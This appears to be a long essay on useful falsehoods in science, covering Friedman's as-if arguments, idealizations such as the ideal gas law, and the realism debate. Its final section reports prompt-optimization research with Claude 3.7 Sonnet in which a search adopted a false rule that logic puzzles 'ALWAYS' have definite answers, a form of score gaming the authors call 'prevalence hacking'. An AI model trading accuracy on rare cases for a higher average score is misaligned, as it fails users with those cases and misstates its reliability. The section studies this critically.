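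Friedman supposes that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free position. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference shrinks or disappears if something shades that side. Leaves don't seek or know anything, but Friedman argues that the hypothesis concerns only their density. He admits, however, that he doesn't know in which circumstances the hypothesis works.

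Milton Friedman's hypothesis that leaves position themselves as if they could move instantly to get the most sunlight gives the wrong prediction when shade appears suddenly. If someone builds a wall beside a tree in July, leaves that could move instantly would rearrange themselves that afternoon. Real leaves stay where they are, and the tree adjusts through later growth. Friedman could answer that sudden shade is outside the hypothesis's range, but he hasn't said what the range is. He prefers another explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. That theory also describes what leaves actually do.

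The best-known example is Friedman's expert billiard player. Friedman says we could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the mathematical formulas for the best directions, judges the angles exactly and calculates almost instantly. We can be confident in this because someone who couldn't reach much the same results would not be an expert. He similarly defends the claim that firms maximise their expected returns by arguing that firms whose behaviour is far from that will tend to lose money and disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Bas van Fraassen later used a similar appeal to survival to explain the success of scientific theories.

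Survival of this kind is evidence about the results a player or firm gets, but not about how they get them. The story about formulas is an unfaithful account of the player's thinking. That makes no difference to someone betting on an ordinary game, but it would matter to a coach, or to anyone predicting what happens on a slightly tilted table. A player who really calculated would allow for the slope on the first shot, while one who relies on habit would probably miss a few times.

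Friedman gives an example of how a theory's usefulness depends on the purpose it is used for. Suppose firms in certain industries set delivered prices by a shared system, and a theory of monopoly-seeking firms predicts when they will do so. An official who wants to prosecute them for conspiracy needs evidence such as letters and memoranda. Friedman says the theory's success in predicting prices doesn't show that it will correctly predict whether such evidence exists, though it gives us somewhat more confidence that it will.

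### The critics

Paul Samuelson, another economist, replied to Friedman in 1963 and named his position the "F-twist". Samuelson argued that a theory is one of its own consequences, so if all its consequences are true, the theory is true. If only some are true, he thought economists should keep those and drop the rest. The false consequences remain a defect, even if the others are useful.

On this view, we should keep the pattern of leaf density and drop the fiction that leaves have knowledge and move instantly. Friedman's paper offers a partial answer, which is that the fiction sums up in one sentence the long list of rules a forecaster would otherwise need for trees in open fields, trees on northern slopes and so on. This brevity is useful, but someone who has only the short version can't tell which of its consequences to drop.

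In 1963 the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that "unrealistic" has several meanings. A statement can be unrealistic because it is incomplete, as when a description of a fall omits the name of the person who dropped the ball. Every statement is unrealistic in that sense. A statement can also be unrealistic because it describes a pure case that never quite occurs, such as a perfect vacuum, or because it is false, like the statement that there is no air in the room. Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions works well for omissions and pure cases, but that doesn't justify plain falsehoods.

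Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, separates three kinds of assumption that Friedman had run together. The sentence "assume there is no air resistance" can express any of them:

- A negligibility assumption is that air resistance has too little effect on this fall to matter.
- A domain assumption is that the formula applies only where there is no air resistance.
- A heuristic assumption is that we will ignore air resistance for now, to make the mathematics easier.

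Musgrave argues that Friedman's claim that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions is false for negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. A formula that neglects air resistance works for a ball dropped from a roof because air does have little effect on the ball. The same assumption is false for a feather, so the formula fails. A domain assumption limits a theory to cases where some condition holds. The less often the condition holds, the fewer cases the theory applies to, and this does not make the theory more significant. A heuristic assumption is a step towards a better calculation, so its falsehood is not a merit of the finished theory.

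According to Nurmi in *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions*, Nagel and Musgrave both complain that Friedman's claim is too sweeping and ignores differences between kinds of assumption. Mäki (2000) divides these kinds further in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, for instance by distinguishing an effect too small to detect from one too small to matter.

Musgrave also conjectures that an assumption can change from one kind to another under criticism without anyone noticing. A defender of the formula might first claim that air makes no difference. After seeing the feather, the defender explains that the formula was meant only for places without air, and later that it was only a first step. The wording stays the same while the claim gets weaker. Vaihinger had described the opposite change, in which people come to believe too much of a fiction. In both cases, readers can't tell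 from the sentence alone how they are supposed to take it.

### How wrong the ideal gas law is

The ideal gas law is a useful fiction whose error we can calculate. For n moles of gas in a volume V at temperature T, it gives the pressure as

P = nRT / V

where R is a constant, 0.0821 if we measure pressure in atmospheres, volume in litres and temperature in kelvins. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that never attract one another. Real molecules have size and do attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both:

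P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

Here b represents the volume that a mole of molecules takes up, and a represents the strength of their attraction. For carbon dioxide, the standard values are about 0.0427 for b and 3.59 for a, in the same units.

For one mole of carbon dioxide in 1 litre at 300 K, roughly room temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. Allowing for the molecules' size raises this to 25.7, because they have less space to move in. Allowing for the attraction between them then lowers it to 22.1, so the ideal figure is about 11% too high. If the same amount of gas fills 22.4 litres at 273 K, the ideal and corrected pressures differ by only about half a percent.

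| One mole of carbon dioxide | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals equation (atm) | Error of the ideal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre at 300 K | 24.6 | 22.1 | +11% |
| 22.4 litres at 273 K | 1.000 | 0.995 | +0.5% |
| 1 litre at 1,026 K | 84.2 | 84.4 | −0.2% |

A chemist can work out the error beforehand. For one mole of a fairly thin gas, the van der Waals pressure is lower than the ideal pressure by a fraction of about

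(a/RT − b) / V

At 300 K the part in brackets is about 0.10 litres, so the difference is about 10% at 1 litre per mole and 1% at 10 litres per mole. A chemist who needs an answer within 1% can use the ideal gas law above roughly 10 litres per mole and the van der Waals equation below that. The van der Waals equation is itself an approximation, so measurements have to confirm this estimate of the error.

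In the last row of the table, at 1,026 K, the ideal gas law is almost exactly right, although the gas is just as dense as in the first row and its molecules have the same size and attraction. Ignoring their size makes the predicted pressure too low, ignoring their attraction makes it too high, and the two errors nearly cancel at that temperature but not when it changes. The accurate prediction is therefore not evidence that either simplifying assumption is close to the truth.

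### What the falsehood contributes

Philosophers disagree about whether a false assumption helps people understand a gas or only makes the calculation easier. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe the interpretation of the ideal gas law as arguably the front line of the debate about truth and understanding.

Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that scientists use idealizations to indicate which factors make no difference to what they are explaining. Halving the volume of a thin gas doubles its pressure, and a physicist who explains this by assuming that the molecules don't attract each other is telling the reader that attraction is not part of the reason. The assumption is false, but the physicist is right that attraction makes no difference here. In a dense gas, it does make a difference. By the van der Waals equation, squeezing a mole of carbon dioxide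 from 1 litre to half a litre at 300 K multiplies the pressure by about 1.8 instead of 2, mostly because of attraction.

Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role. In *True Enough* (2004), she calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods" and says they exemplify features they share with the facts, as a paint sample displays the colour a wall will have. A smooth curve drawn through scattered measurements may miss every one of them and still show the trend. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she writes that scientists ought to neglect some details, because too much information hides the pattern. On this account, a model can be better than the full truth even for someone who has time to read all the details.

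Angela Potochnik thinks that idealization is everywhere in science and that scientists make little effort to remove it. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of her book on the subject, Currie summarises her thesis as the view that science ultimately pursues human understanding instead of truth. The world has many overlapping causal patterns, and a scientist who wants to see one of them has to misdescribe the others. One biologist may assume that a bird's feather colour follows a simple rule of inheritance, while another works out the genes in detail, and neither model is an unfinished version of the other. But in *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik also argues that this understanding produces scientific knowledge of the causal patterns.

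Nancy Cartwright, in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), argues that the basic laws themselves are false. If we read the law of gravitation as giving the total force between two bodies, it is false whenever the bodies also carry an electric charge. Physicists explain a real situation by fitting it to a simplified model in which the laws do hold. Accepting false laws gives them generality, since one law can serve in many models. Using these models takes some skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Anthony Appiah, drawing on Cartwright's later work, describes using a model as knowing which inferences to make from it and which to avoid.

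Alisa Bokulich defends fictions that describe things that don't exist at all. Her main example is the use of classical orbits to explain the light that highly excited atoms absorb in a strong magnetic field. Electrons don't travel along such orbits, but physicists can use them to work out correctly how the pattern of absorption would change if the conditions changed, and Bokulich counts that as explaining the pattern. In *How Scientific Models Can Explain* (2011), she adds that physicists must justify applying the model by showing that the phenomenon falls within its range.

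Sullivan and Khalifa (2018), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that these accounts give the falsehoods too much credit. They accept that idealizations often advance understanding, but deny that the false part, as a falsehood, adds to the understanding itself. It may have the practical benefit of making a theory easier to handle. For a thin gas, the understanding would come from truths such as that molecules strike the walls harder and more often when the gas is hotter, and that attraction between them hardly changes the result. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* even interprets Elgin this way, treating the falsehoods as instruments that give scientists access to partial truths.

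Sullivan and Khalifa seem to be right about the thin gas, because we can replace "there is no attraction" with "attraction changes the pressure by less than 1%" and lose no understanding. We may not be able to do the same for every model. If a pattern becomes visible only when we leave things out, as Elgin claims, a reader given all the corrections might never see it. But Sullivan and Khalifa could still call the benefit of leaving things out practical, because it depends on what readers are able to notice.

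The two sides differ less than they seem to about when to keep a falsehood. Strevens requires that the neglected factor really make no difference. Elgin requires the falsehood to share a feature with the facts, Potochnik requires it to reveal a real causal pattern, and Bokulich requires it to give correct answers about what would happen if things were different. Checking any of these conditions requires knowing something about the world besides the fact that the falsehood raised a score.

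### When a fiction is acceptable

From this history we can draw four conditions for keeping a false statement in use:

1. Someone knows that it is false.
2. Someone has stated the range of cases in which it works.
3. Someone has put a limit on its error within that range.
4. The people who use it know these things.

Vaihinger's fictions differ from mistaken hypotheses in that they are known to be false. The range in which a fiction works and the size of its error are ideas from Friedman's treatment of falling bodies. The history of Smith's economics shows why a fiction's users must also know that it is false. If they take it for fact, they will sooner or later apply it where it doesn't work.

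The ideal gas law meets all four conditions, at least for a chemist who has learned about real gases. So does Vaihinger's example of treating a circle as a polygon. A regular hexagon inscribed in a circle has about 17% less area than the circle, and a regular polygon with 100 sides has about 0.07% less, so anyone can choose enough sides for the accuracy they need. Friedman's example of the leaves meets fewer conditions. Readers can tell from the words "as if" that it is a fiction, but nobody has stated the range in which it works.

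The four conditions apply to someone who keeps a statement for its usefulness, whether or not it is true. They don't forbid honest mistakes, so physicists were not irresponsible when they used Newton's mechanics successfully for two centuries without knowing that it was false. Physicists held it as a hypothesis and tested it as one. Once Einstein's theory of relativity had replaced it, they could keep it as a fiction with a known error. At a hundredth of the speed of light, for example, it gives a moving body's momentum about 0.005% too low.

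A developer who selects explanations only by their scores doesn't learn from the search whether an explanation is false or where it stops working. One such search produced the false rule that certain logic puzzles always have definite answers. The evidence for the rule covers only puzzles like those in the test, but its wording includes "ALWAYS", which implies that it has no limit.

Selection comes closest to meeting the condition about error. If a model with this rule in its prompt answers 92 of 100 new puzzles correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval puts its accuracy on similar puzzles between about 85% and 96%. This interval does limit the error, but only on average across puzzles. If the correct answer to 8 of the 100 puzzles is "unknown", a model that follows the rule strictly gets all 8 wrong, so it can score 92% overall and still fail every puzzle of that kind. The chemist, by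 contrast, can estimate the error of the ideal gas law for each volume and temperature.

The recipient isn't told that the rule is false either, because the prompt states it as fact. A developer who knew the rule was false could reword it to mention its exceptions, like the factory's rule about rattling machines: "Treat these puzzles as if they had definite answers, though a few do not." But the developer would first have to find out that some of the puzzles have no definite answer, which the score alone doesn't show.

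## Whether success is evidence of truth

A high score on one set of cases may not show that an explanation is true. But some explanations keep working for decades, even on cases nobody had thought of when the explanations were first proposed. Many philosophers hold that such explanations are probably true, or nearly true. If these philosophers are right, a search that keeps testing for usefulness will mostly end up with true explanations, and useful falsehoods will mainly be a problem when trials are short.

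### The no-miracles argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here is the view that science aims to describe the world truly, including the parts nobody can observe, and sometimes manages it. Bastianelli, in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, reports that Putnam still defended the argument in 2012. It has four steps:

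1. Many scientific theories keep making correct predictions.
2. If these theories were true, or nearly true, we would expect that.
3. No other explanation of their success is as good.
4. So they are probably true, or nearly true.

Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, gives the example of physicists who calculate as if there were electrons and correctly predict what they will observe. Their success is unsurprising if electrons exist and the theory is partly right about how they behave. If electrons don't exist, the success needs some other explanation.

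Putnam takes a second piece of evidence from the philosopher Richard Boyd. When physicists replace a theory, they usually look for one that contains the old laws as a special case, as relativity contains Newton's laws for slow bodies. Keeping only the old theory's correct predictions would often be easier. Looking for a theory that also keeps the old laws makes sense if those laws were close to the truth, and Putnam credits this approach with discoveries such as Neptune and the positron.

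The conclusion does not strictly follow from the steps. Musgrave, in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, notes that one explanation of sea fossils on mountaintops is that Martians put them there to surprise us. Even the best explanation anyone has thought of may be false. He therefore concludes only that it is reasonable to believe, tentatively, that the best available explanation is true. This is less reassuring if nobody may have thought of the true explanation, because the best of the others would then be false.

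### Successful theories that were false

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered the argument with history. He listed theories that were once successful but relied on things we no longer believe in:

- the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy
- the humours of ancient medicine
- the effluvia that supposedly caused static electricity
- a geology built around a universal flood
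- phlogiston, a substance that burning was thought to release
- caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- the vital forces of physiology
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation
- the ethers that were supposed to carry light and electromagnetism

He thought he could name half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose central terms refer to real things, though he didn't count them.

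The optical ether is an awkward case for realists. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as waves in this ether and implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters found the spot, and Fresnel had not adjusted the theory to fit this surprising result.

Laudan also argued against inferring a theory's success from its truth. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, but his theory was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Being nearly true doesn't guarantee good predictions either. If "nearly true" means that a theory has more true consequences than false ones, all the consequences scientists have tested so far could still be among the false ones.

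Realists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports Peter Lewis's point that if most past theories were false, most successful ones could be false even if success is a good test of truth, as in the pool of 1,000 explanations. Judging the test therefore requires counting the false theories that failed as well as those that succeeded. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accept 72% of them. His sample is fairer than Laudan's, but the argument counts theories as true because people accept them now, which is the inference in dispute.

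Musgrave objects that most of the theories Laudan cites succeeded only partly, since they later failed tests. He would appeal to a theory's complete truth only to explain complete success. But he concedes that complete success is rare in the history of science and perhaps never happens, so realists still have to explain partial success.

Another reply is to count only novel successes, which are correct predictions of facts that were not used to build the theory. This removes many of Laudan's cases but not all, and Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled lists of false theories with apparently novel successes. For example, Niels Bohr's false theory that electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits correctly predicted the colours of light that ionised helium gives off.

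Vickers's list also includes the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the sun. With the Earth's distance as 1, the planets from Venus outward should be at

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2, ...

The Titius-Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun fitted the known planets, but it also predicted one at 2.8 astronomical units (AU), where none was known. Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 at 19.2 AU, where the rule gives 19.6, and the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801 at 2.8 AU. Then in 1846 they discovered Neptune at 30.1 AU, where the rule gives 38.8. The two earlier successful predictions had made the rule look much better than it was.

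### What survival explains

Bas van Fraassen rejects the claim that truth is the best explanation of success. He thinks science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory doesn't require believing what it implies about things we can't observe. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that we can explain why a mouse runs from a cat without supposing that it correctly perceives an enemy, because species that couldn't cope with their enemies have died out. In the same way, scientists dropped the theories that failed, so it is no miracle that the remaining ones succeed.

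Selection explains why current theories have good records, but not why any particular theory has one. The philosopher Peter Lipton imagined a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all its members have red hair, but to explain why a particular member does, we have to look at something like her genes.

Survival also gives no reason to expect further success. Suppose 1,024 people each predict the winners of ten tennis matches by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all ten right. Selection fully explains that perfect record, yet the same person's next prediction has only an even chance of being right. If that person also gets the next ten right, coin-tossing becomes a poor explanation, because it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. Scientific theories that keep succeeding after scientists have chosen them are more like this second case.

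Van Fraassen adds that the surviving theories "latched on to actual regularities in nature". A theory that captures a real regularity will keep working wherever the regularity holds, even if the theory is wrong about the hidden cause. This explains why a theory succeeds on more cases of the same kind, but less clearly why it should succeed on a new kind. K. Brad Wray defends van Fraassen by comparing theories to species. A species that has survived so far should go on surviving unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. But a new kind of case is like a change of environment, so the comparison doesn't explain why a theory should succeed there. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science in the External Physical World* (2024) tries to strengthen the account by adding that scientists keep only theories that make falsifiable claims about the physical world,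 so a theory's survival depends partly on what the world is like.

Musgrave thinks van Fraassen's alternative explains nothing. Saying "everything observable is as if this theory were true" doesn't explain why the theory's predictions come out right, just as "it is as if it were raining" doesn't explain why the streets are wet. He admits, though, that no observation could favour the truth of the theory over this weaker claim, because both imply the same observations. This concession matters a lot if we want to know how probable the theory is, but less for claims about things we can observe, because being right about everything observable then amounts to being true. We can check whether certain logic puzzles always have definite answers, so van Fraassen and the realists could agree on how to find out.

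### Crediting the parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend a narrower form of realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both accept that many successful theories were false as wholes, and hold that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Kitcher separates the posits used in a theory's explanations from those that the theory merely presupposes.

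A false theory can make correct predictions when part of it corresponds to something real, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. The outer planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus explained that this happens when the Earth overtakes them on its yearly journey round the sun. Ptolemy put the Earth at rest but had each outer planet travel round a small extra circle once a year. As Musgrave points out, this circle corresponds to the Earth's real motion, so Ptolemy predicted the backward movements correctly. Musgrave describes such successes as partial truth. "All swans are white" is false because Australia has black ones, but it works for European birdwatchers because "all European swans are white" is true.

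We can identify which assumptions a successful prediction supports by writing out how the theory leads to it and removing one assumption at a time. If the prediction no longer follows, we look for a weaker assumption that restores it. For example, a chemist who believes in caloric mixes 1 kilogram of water at 80 °C with 3 kilograms at 20 °C. She assumes that heat is a fluid, that nothing creates or destroys it, and that whatever leaves the hot water enters the cold. She predicts 35 °C, because the hot water then cools by 45 degrees while three times as much cold water warms by 15. The same prediction follows from the weaker assumption that the cold water gains as much heat as the hot water loses. The experiment therefore supports the weaker assumption and gives no separate support to the idea that heat is a fluid. Count Rumford later found that boring a cannon gave off heat for as long as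 the boring continued, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of fluid.

Psillos first proposed that a hypothesis earns credit for a successful prediction if the prediction doesn't follow without it and no other reasonable available hypothesis could replace it. Lyons objected that whether anyone has a replacement has no bearing on whether the original hypothesis contributed. Vickers and Mario Alai changed the test to the one that caloric fails, in which a hypothesis gets no credit if it contributed only by implying something weaker that would have been enough for the prediction.

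This raises the problem of where to stop weakening. Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, which give about 4% for light falling straight onto ordinary glass. He thought of light as vibrations in an ether, but physicists later derived the same equations from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields. Henri Poincaré concluded that scientists can know the relations such equations express but not the nature of the things related. Vickers worries that his own test may push realists to this position, though Alai denies that it does.

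Kyle Stanford has a more serious objection. He suspects that philosophers identify the working parts of an old theory by looking at which parts scientists kept. These parts then look true as well, because we judge truth by current theories. Psillos replies that we can find the working parts without knowing what replaced the theory. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts each century, and Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds of this shift, leaving about 43 unexplained. Einstein could see that Newton's law of attraction was responsible for that success, so he required his own theory to reproduce the law as a special case. The test on the caloric theory doesn't depend on hindsight either, since it needs only the chemist's own reasoning. But somebody has to think of the weaker assumption, which is much easier once the stronger one has failed.

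### Did evolution give us true beliefs?

The same question arises about minds, because natural selection shaped them through their usefulness. Alvin Plantinga argued that selection acts on what creatures do, so beliefs affect it only through the behaviour they cause. He imagined a prehistoric man named Paul who wants to pet a tiger but survives because he believes the best way to pet it is to run away. Plantinga concluded that anyone who thinks unguided evolution produced our minds has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in unguided evolution.

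Paul's false belief saves him only because it happens to fit an odd desire. If he also believes that running away is the best way to pet his dog, he will never pet it. A true belief about how to get near animals would help him whatever he wanted to do, while a false one would help only when it happened to fit the desire he had.

Stephen Stich gave another reason to doubt that evolution favours truth. A mind that makes many minor mistakes can do better than a more accurate one, as with an animal that flees from every rustle. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett reply in "The evolution of misbelief" (2009) that such an animal may just be acting cautiously, without believing that a predator is there. They looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured because the beliefs themselves were useful, and excluded lucky accidents, by-products and cautious habits of action. Of the candidates they examined,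 only positive illusions, such as a somewhat inflated view of oneself, qualified.

The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem of Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues concerns perception. Two animals with the same senses choose between options. Each percept could have come from several states of the world, with known probabilities, and each state has a payoff. The "truth" animal works out which state most probably caused the percept and acts as if that state were certain. The "fitness" animal averages the payoffs of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem considers all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. If there are n different percepts, the chance that the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy is at least

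(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 78% for 10 percepts and 98% for 100.

The theorem's result depends heavily on its definition of the truth strategy, which considers only the likeliest state behind each percept. Suppose one percept has a 40% chance of coming from a state worth 0 and a 30% chance of coming from each of two states worth 10. Another percept guarantees 5. The truth animal values the first at 0 and takes the second. The fitness animal values the first at 6 and takes it. But the fitness animal wins by using more accurate information, since it considers every possible state. The theorem also scores each animal on one set of payoffs at a time, and those payoffs need not have any orderly relation to the world.

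Simulations also suggest that perceptions can be useful without being accurate. Hoffman, in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, concludes that natural selection generally drives accurate perceptions to extinction when they compete with equally complex ones tuned to fitness. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs the model behind this claim using bananas that range from green through yellow to black. An animal sees each banana as one of four signals, ranks the signals, and picks the banana with the highest-ranked signal out of three. An accurate sense must keep the signals in the same order as the colours. If yellow bananas are the most nutritious, the best order-preserving sense scores 0.48 on average. The best sense of any kind scores 0.67, because it gives the same signal to green and black bananas that are equally poor food. If nutrition instead rose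 along the colour scale, the most useful sense would preserve the order and score 0.74.

Martínez then changes the model so that the animal has two possible responses, each of which is best in a different context. The part that senses the banana has no information about the context, so it can no longer simply signal good or bad. The most useful signal now carries a lot of information about the banana itself. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for very simple animals that act on a single cue.

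*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) extends this to many goals. It describes a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were the frog's only goal, it could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if the best food is in fresh water, the frog also has to tell those two apart, so its perception comes closer to the water's actual saltiness. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

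This depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. A frog that could switch between one sense for laying eggs and another for feeding could keep both crude. The goals also have to require different distinctions. A hundred goals that all require moderately salty water would put no more pressure on the frog than one such goal would.

### When success is stronger evidence

Success is evidence of truth to the extent that a false explanation was likely to fail. Passing a test multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by t/f, where t is the chance that a true explanation passes and f is the chance that a false one does, just as in selection from a pool.

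Musgrave's example of a straight line shows why novel predictions count for more than fitting known data. A scientist finds that a quantity P is 3 when Q is 0, and 10 when Q is 1. She draws the line P = 7Q + 3, which fits both measurements. Some straight line passes through any two points, so t/f is 1 and the fit is no evidence for the line. The line also predicts that P is 17 when Q is 2. If P could have been any whole number from 1 to 100, a wrong line would predict the correct value about one time in a hundred, so a correct prediction would multiply the odds that the line is true by about 100.

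Selection can remove this advantage. Suppose she starts with 1,000 false formulas that fit the first two points and keeps those that also give 17 at Q = 2. About ten will pass by luck. The third measurement wasn't used to write the formulas, but she used it to choose among them, so it can't show that the chosen ones are better than lucky guesses. To test them, she needs a measurement she didn't use to choose them.

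Success in varied cases is stronger evidence of truth because an error that doesn't show up in one case tends not to show up in similar ones. A thousand measurements of dense carbon dioxide at 1,026 K would confirm the ideal gas law, but one at 300 K would reveal its error.

Even varied successes leave some false rivals standing. The formula

P = 7Q + 3 + cQ(Q − 1)(Q − 2)

gives the right answer at Q = 0, 1 and 2 whatever the value of c. The three measurements can't tell the straight line from any of these rivals, so if the scientist prefers the line, it is because she finds the others less plausible. Success is strong evidence only when there are few plausible false rivals that would have succeeded too. Stanford argues that scientists have often failed to think of the alternatives that later replaced their theories, so the number of rivals they know about may be far too low. For the rivals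 they do know about, the most informative test is one where the predictions differ. At Q = 3, the line predicts 24 and the rival with c = 1 predicts 30.

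## False instructions and lessons that improve a model's performance

The best-documented false sentence that seems to help a model is the rule that certain logic puzzles always have definite answers. Melcer and colleagues traced this rule to the mistake that produced it.

### How a false rule got into a prompt

The puzzles come from a set called Web of Lies. In a simple example, Alice says that Bob is lying, Bob says that Charlie is telling the truth, and Charlie is lying. Bob is therefore lying too, and Alice is telling the truth. The real puzzles involve many more people and ask about three of them. Sometimes the clues don't determine whether one of the three is truthful, so the correct answer for that person is "unknown".

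In the run that produced the rule, one call to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzles and another acted as a critic, scoring each solution from 0 to 100. The critic didn't see the correct answers, which the optimizer used only to improve the critic's instructions.

In one batch, the solver answered "unknown" to everything. On a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the critic gave this answer 0 and wrote that all three tell the truth. The score was fair, because the clues determine two of the three, but the critic's answer was also wrong, because they leave the third undetermined. A further call turned the batch's criticisms into general advice, including the claim that such puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers". The next version of the prompt included that claim, labelled "IMPORTANT". Two rounds later, the label was "CRITICAL" and the claim included "ALWAYS".

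The rule against answering "unknown" can raise the score because "unknown" is rarely the correct answer, and the model is usually wrong when it gives it. Melcer and colleagues use the term "prevalence hacking" for prompts that make a model do worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones. Suppose that a model answers "unknown" to 20 of 100 puzzles and is right about 4 of them. Forbidding "unknown" loses those 4 puzzles, but it still raises the score if the model, made to keep working, solves more than 4 of the other 16.

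When the feedback came from the correct answers instead of a critic, it had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" is the right answer. The prompts then usually gave softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice is closer to the truth, but Melcer and colleagues report that the model often followed it only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the model can solve 10 of the 16 puzzles if it persists. If it fully follows the softer, truer advice, it gains 10 puzzles and keeps the 4 correct "unknowns". If it persists on only half of the 16, it gains about 5. With the false rule, it gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. The false rule beats the softer advice only because the model doesn't follow the softer advice properly. The novices who did better with the false rule about rattling machines are a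 similar case.

Melcer and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt mattered. They divided it into eight sections and measured accuracy with each section removed, and with each section alone, five times per version. The section containing the rule made a difference, but it also contains a lot of sound advice, such as to assume that someone is lying and follow the consequences, and the false claim appears again elsewhere in the prompt. The test therefore doesn't show how much the false sentence contributed. A direct test would change only that sentence, for example to "nearly all of these puzzles have definite answers", and compare the scores. Their explanation of why the softer advice did worse is based on reading the prompts and outputs, not on such a test.

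This prompt was chosen for study because it had performed unusually well, so it doesn't show how often a search keeps a false rule.

### Training on wrong answers

If wrong feedback can still lead to a better prompt, prompt optimization may not need correct answers. Melcer and colleagues tested this by giving the optimizer wrong answers to the training questions. They used the option after the correct one for multiple-choice science questions, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the correct number changed by up to 10 for an arithmetic task. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three.

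The experiment is fair evidence that wrong answers do no great harm when the optimizer adopts every prompt, but it provides very little evidence about setups that test new prompts before adopting them. Each setup that adopted prompts automatically had 30 trials, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 0.8 standard deviations. Each setup that tested prompts first had only 5 trials, which gave a 12% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

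Leaving out the answers did lower accuracy on Web of Lies when the optimizer adopted every prompt. This may be partly because even a wrong answer shows what form an answer takes. Melcer and colleagues think that optimized prompts mostly teach general habits, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown" and keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit. The prompts rarely contain a lesson from a particular question, so a wrong answer to that question does little harm.

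Correct answers may matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing one. In an exploratory comparison on the arithmetic task, all the prompts were written using wrong training answers. Those the optimizer chose using wrong answers did worse than those it chose using correct ones (p = 0.024). This was one of six such comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Prompts whose meaning hardly mattered

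Earlier studies had found that a prompt can work without describing the task correctly. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompts for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly. Others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes too long spoils the stock. Still others asked the wrong question, such as whether the text was sports news.

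After a small number of training examples, models did just as well with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading question than with proper instructions, but often did as well with another kind. GPT-3, by far the largest model in the study, did about equally well with instructive, irrelevant and misleading prompts after 16 examples. Prompts with no added text gave much worse results.

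These models were learning from examples, so they could work out the task without the instructions. The exception was T0++, which its developers had trained on more instruction datasets than the others. Without examples, its accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt, though it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones. More training on instructions seems to have made the wording matter more, at least in that case.

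Webson and Pavlick also cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that models did as well when the worked examples in a prompt had incorrect labels as when they had correct ones. The examples seem to have helped by showing what the inputs look like and which answers are possible. The experiment with wrong training answers found something similar with a much stronger model, but there the wrong answers influenced how the prompt was written instead of appearing in it.

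Some prompts flatter the model. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested 60 combinations of phrases on school-level maths problems. The openings included "You are an expert mathematician" and "You are a professor of mathematics", which are plainly false of a language model, and the endings included "This will be fun!" The results varied by model. When the models reasoned step by step on 100 problems, Mistral-7B solved 35 with no added message and about 40 on average across the 60 combinations. Llama2-13B solved 47 with no message and 45 on average with one. Llama2-70B gained about 3 problems, but without step-by-step reasoning it did best with no message. Battle and Gollapudi conclude that there may be no real trend.

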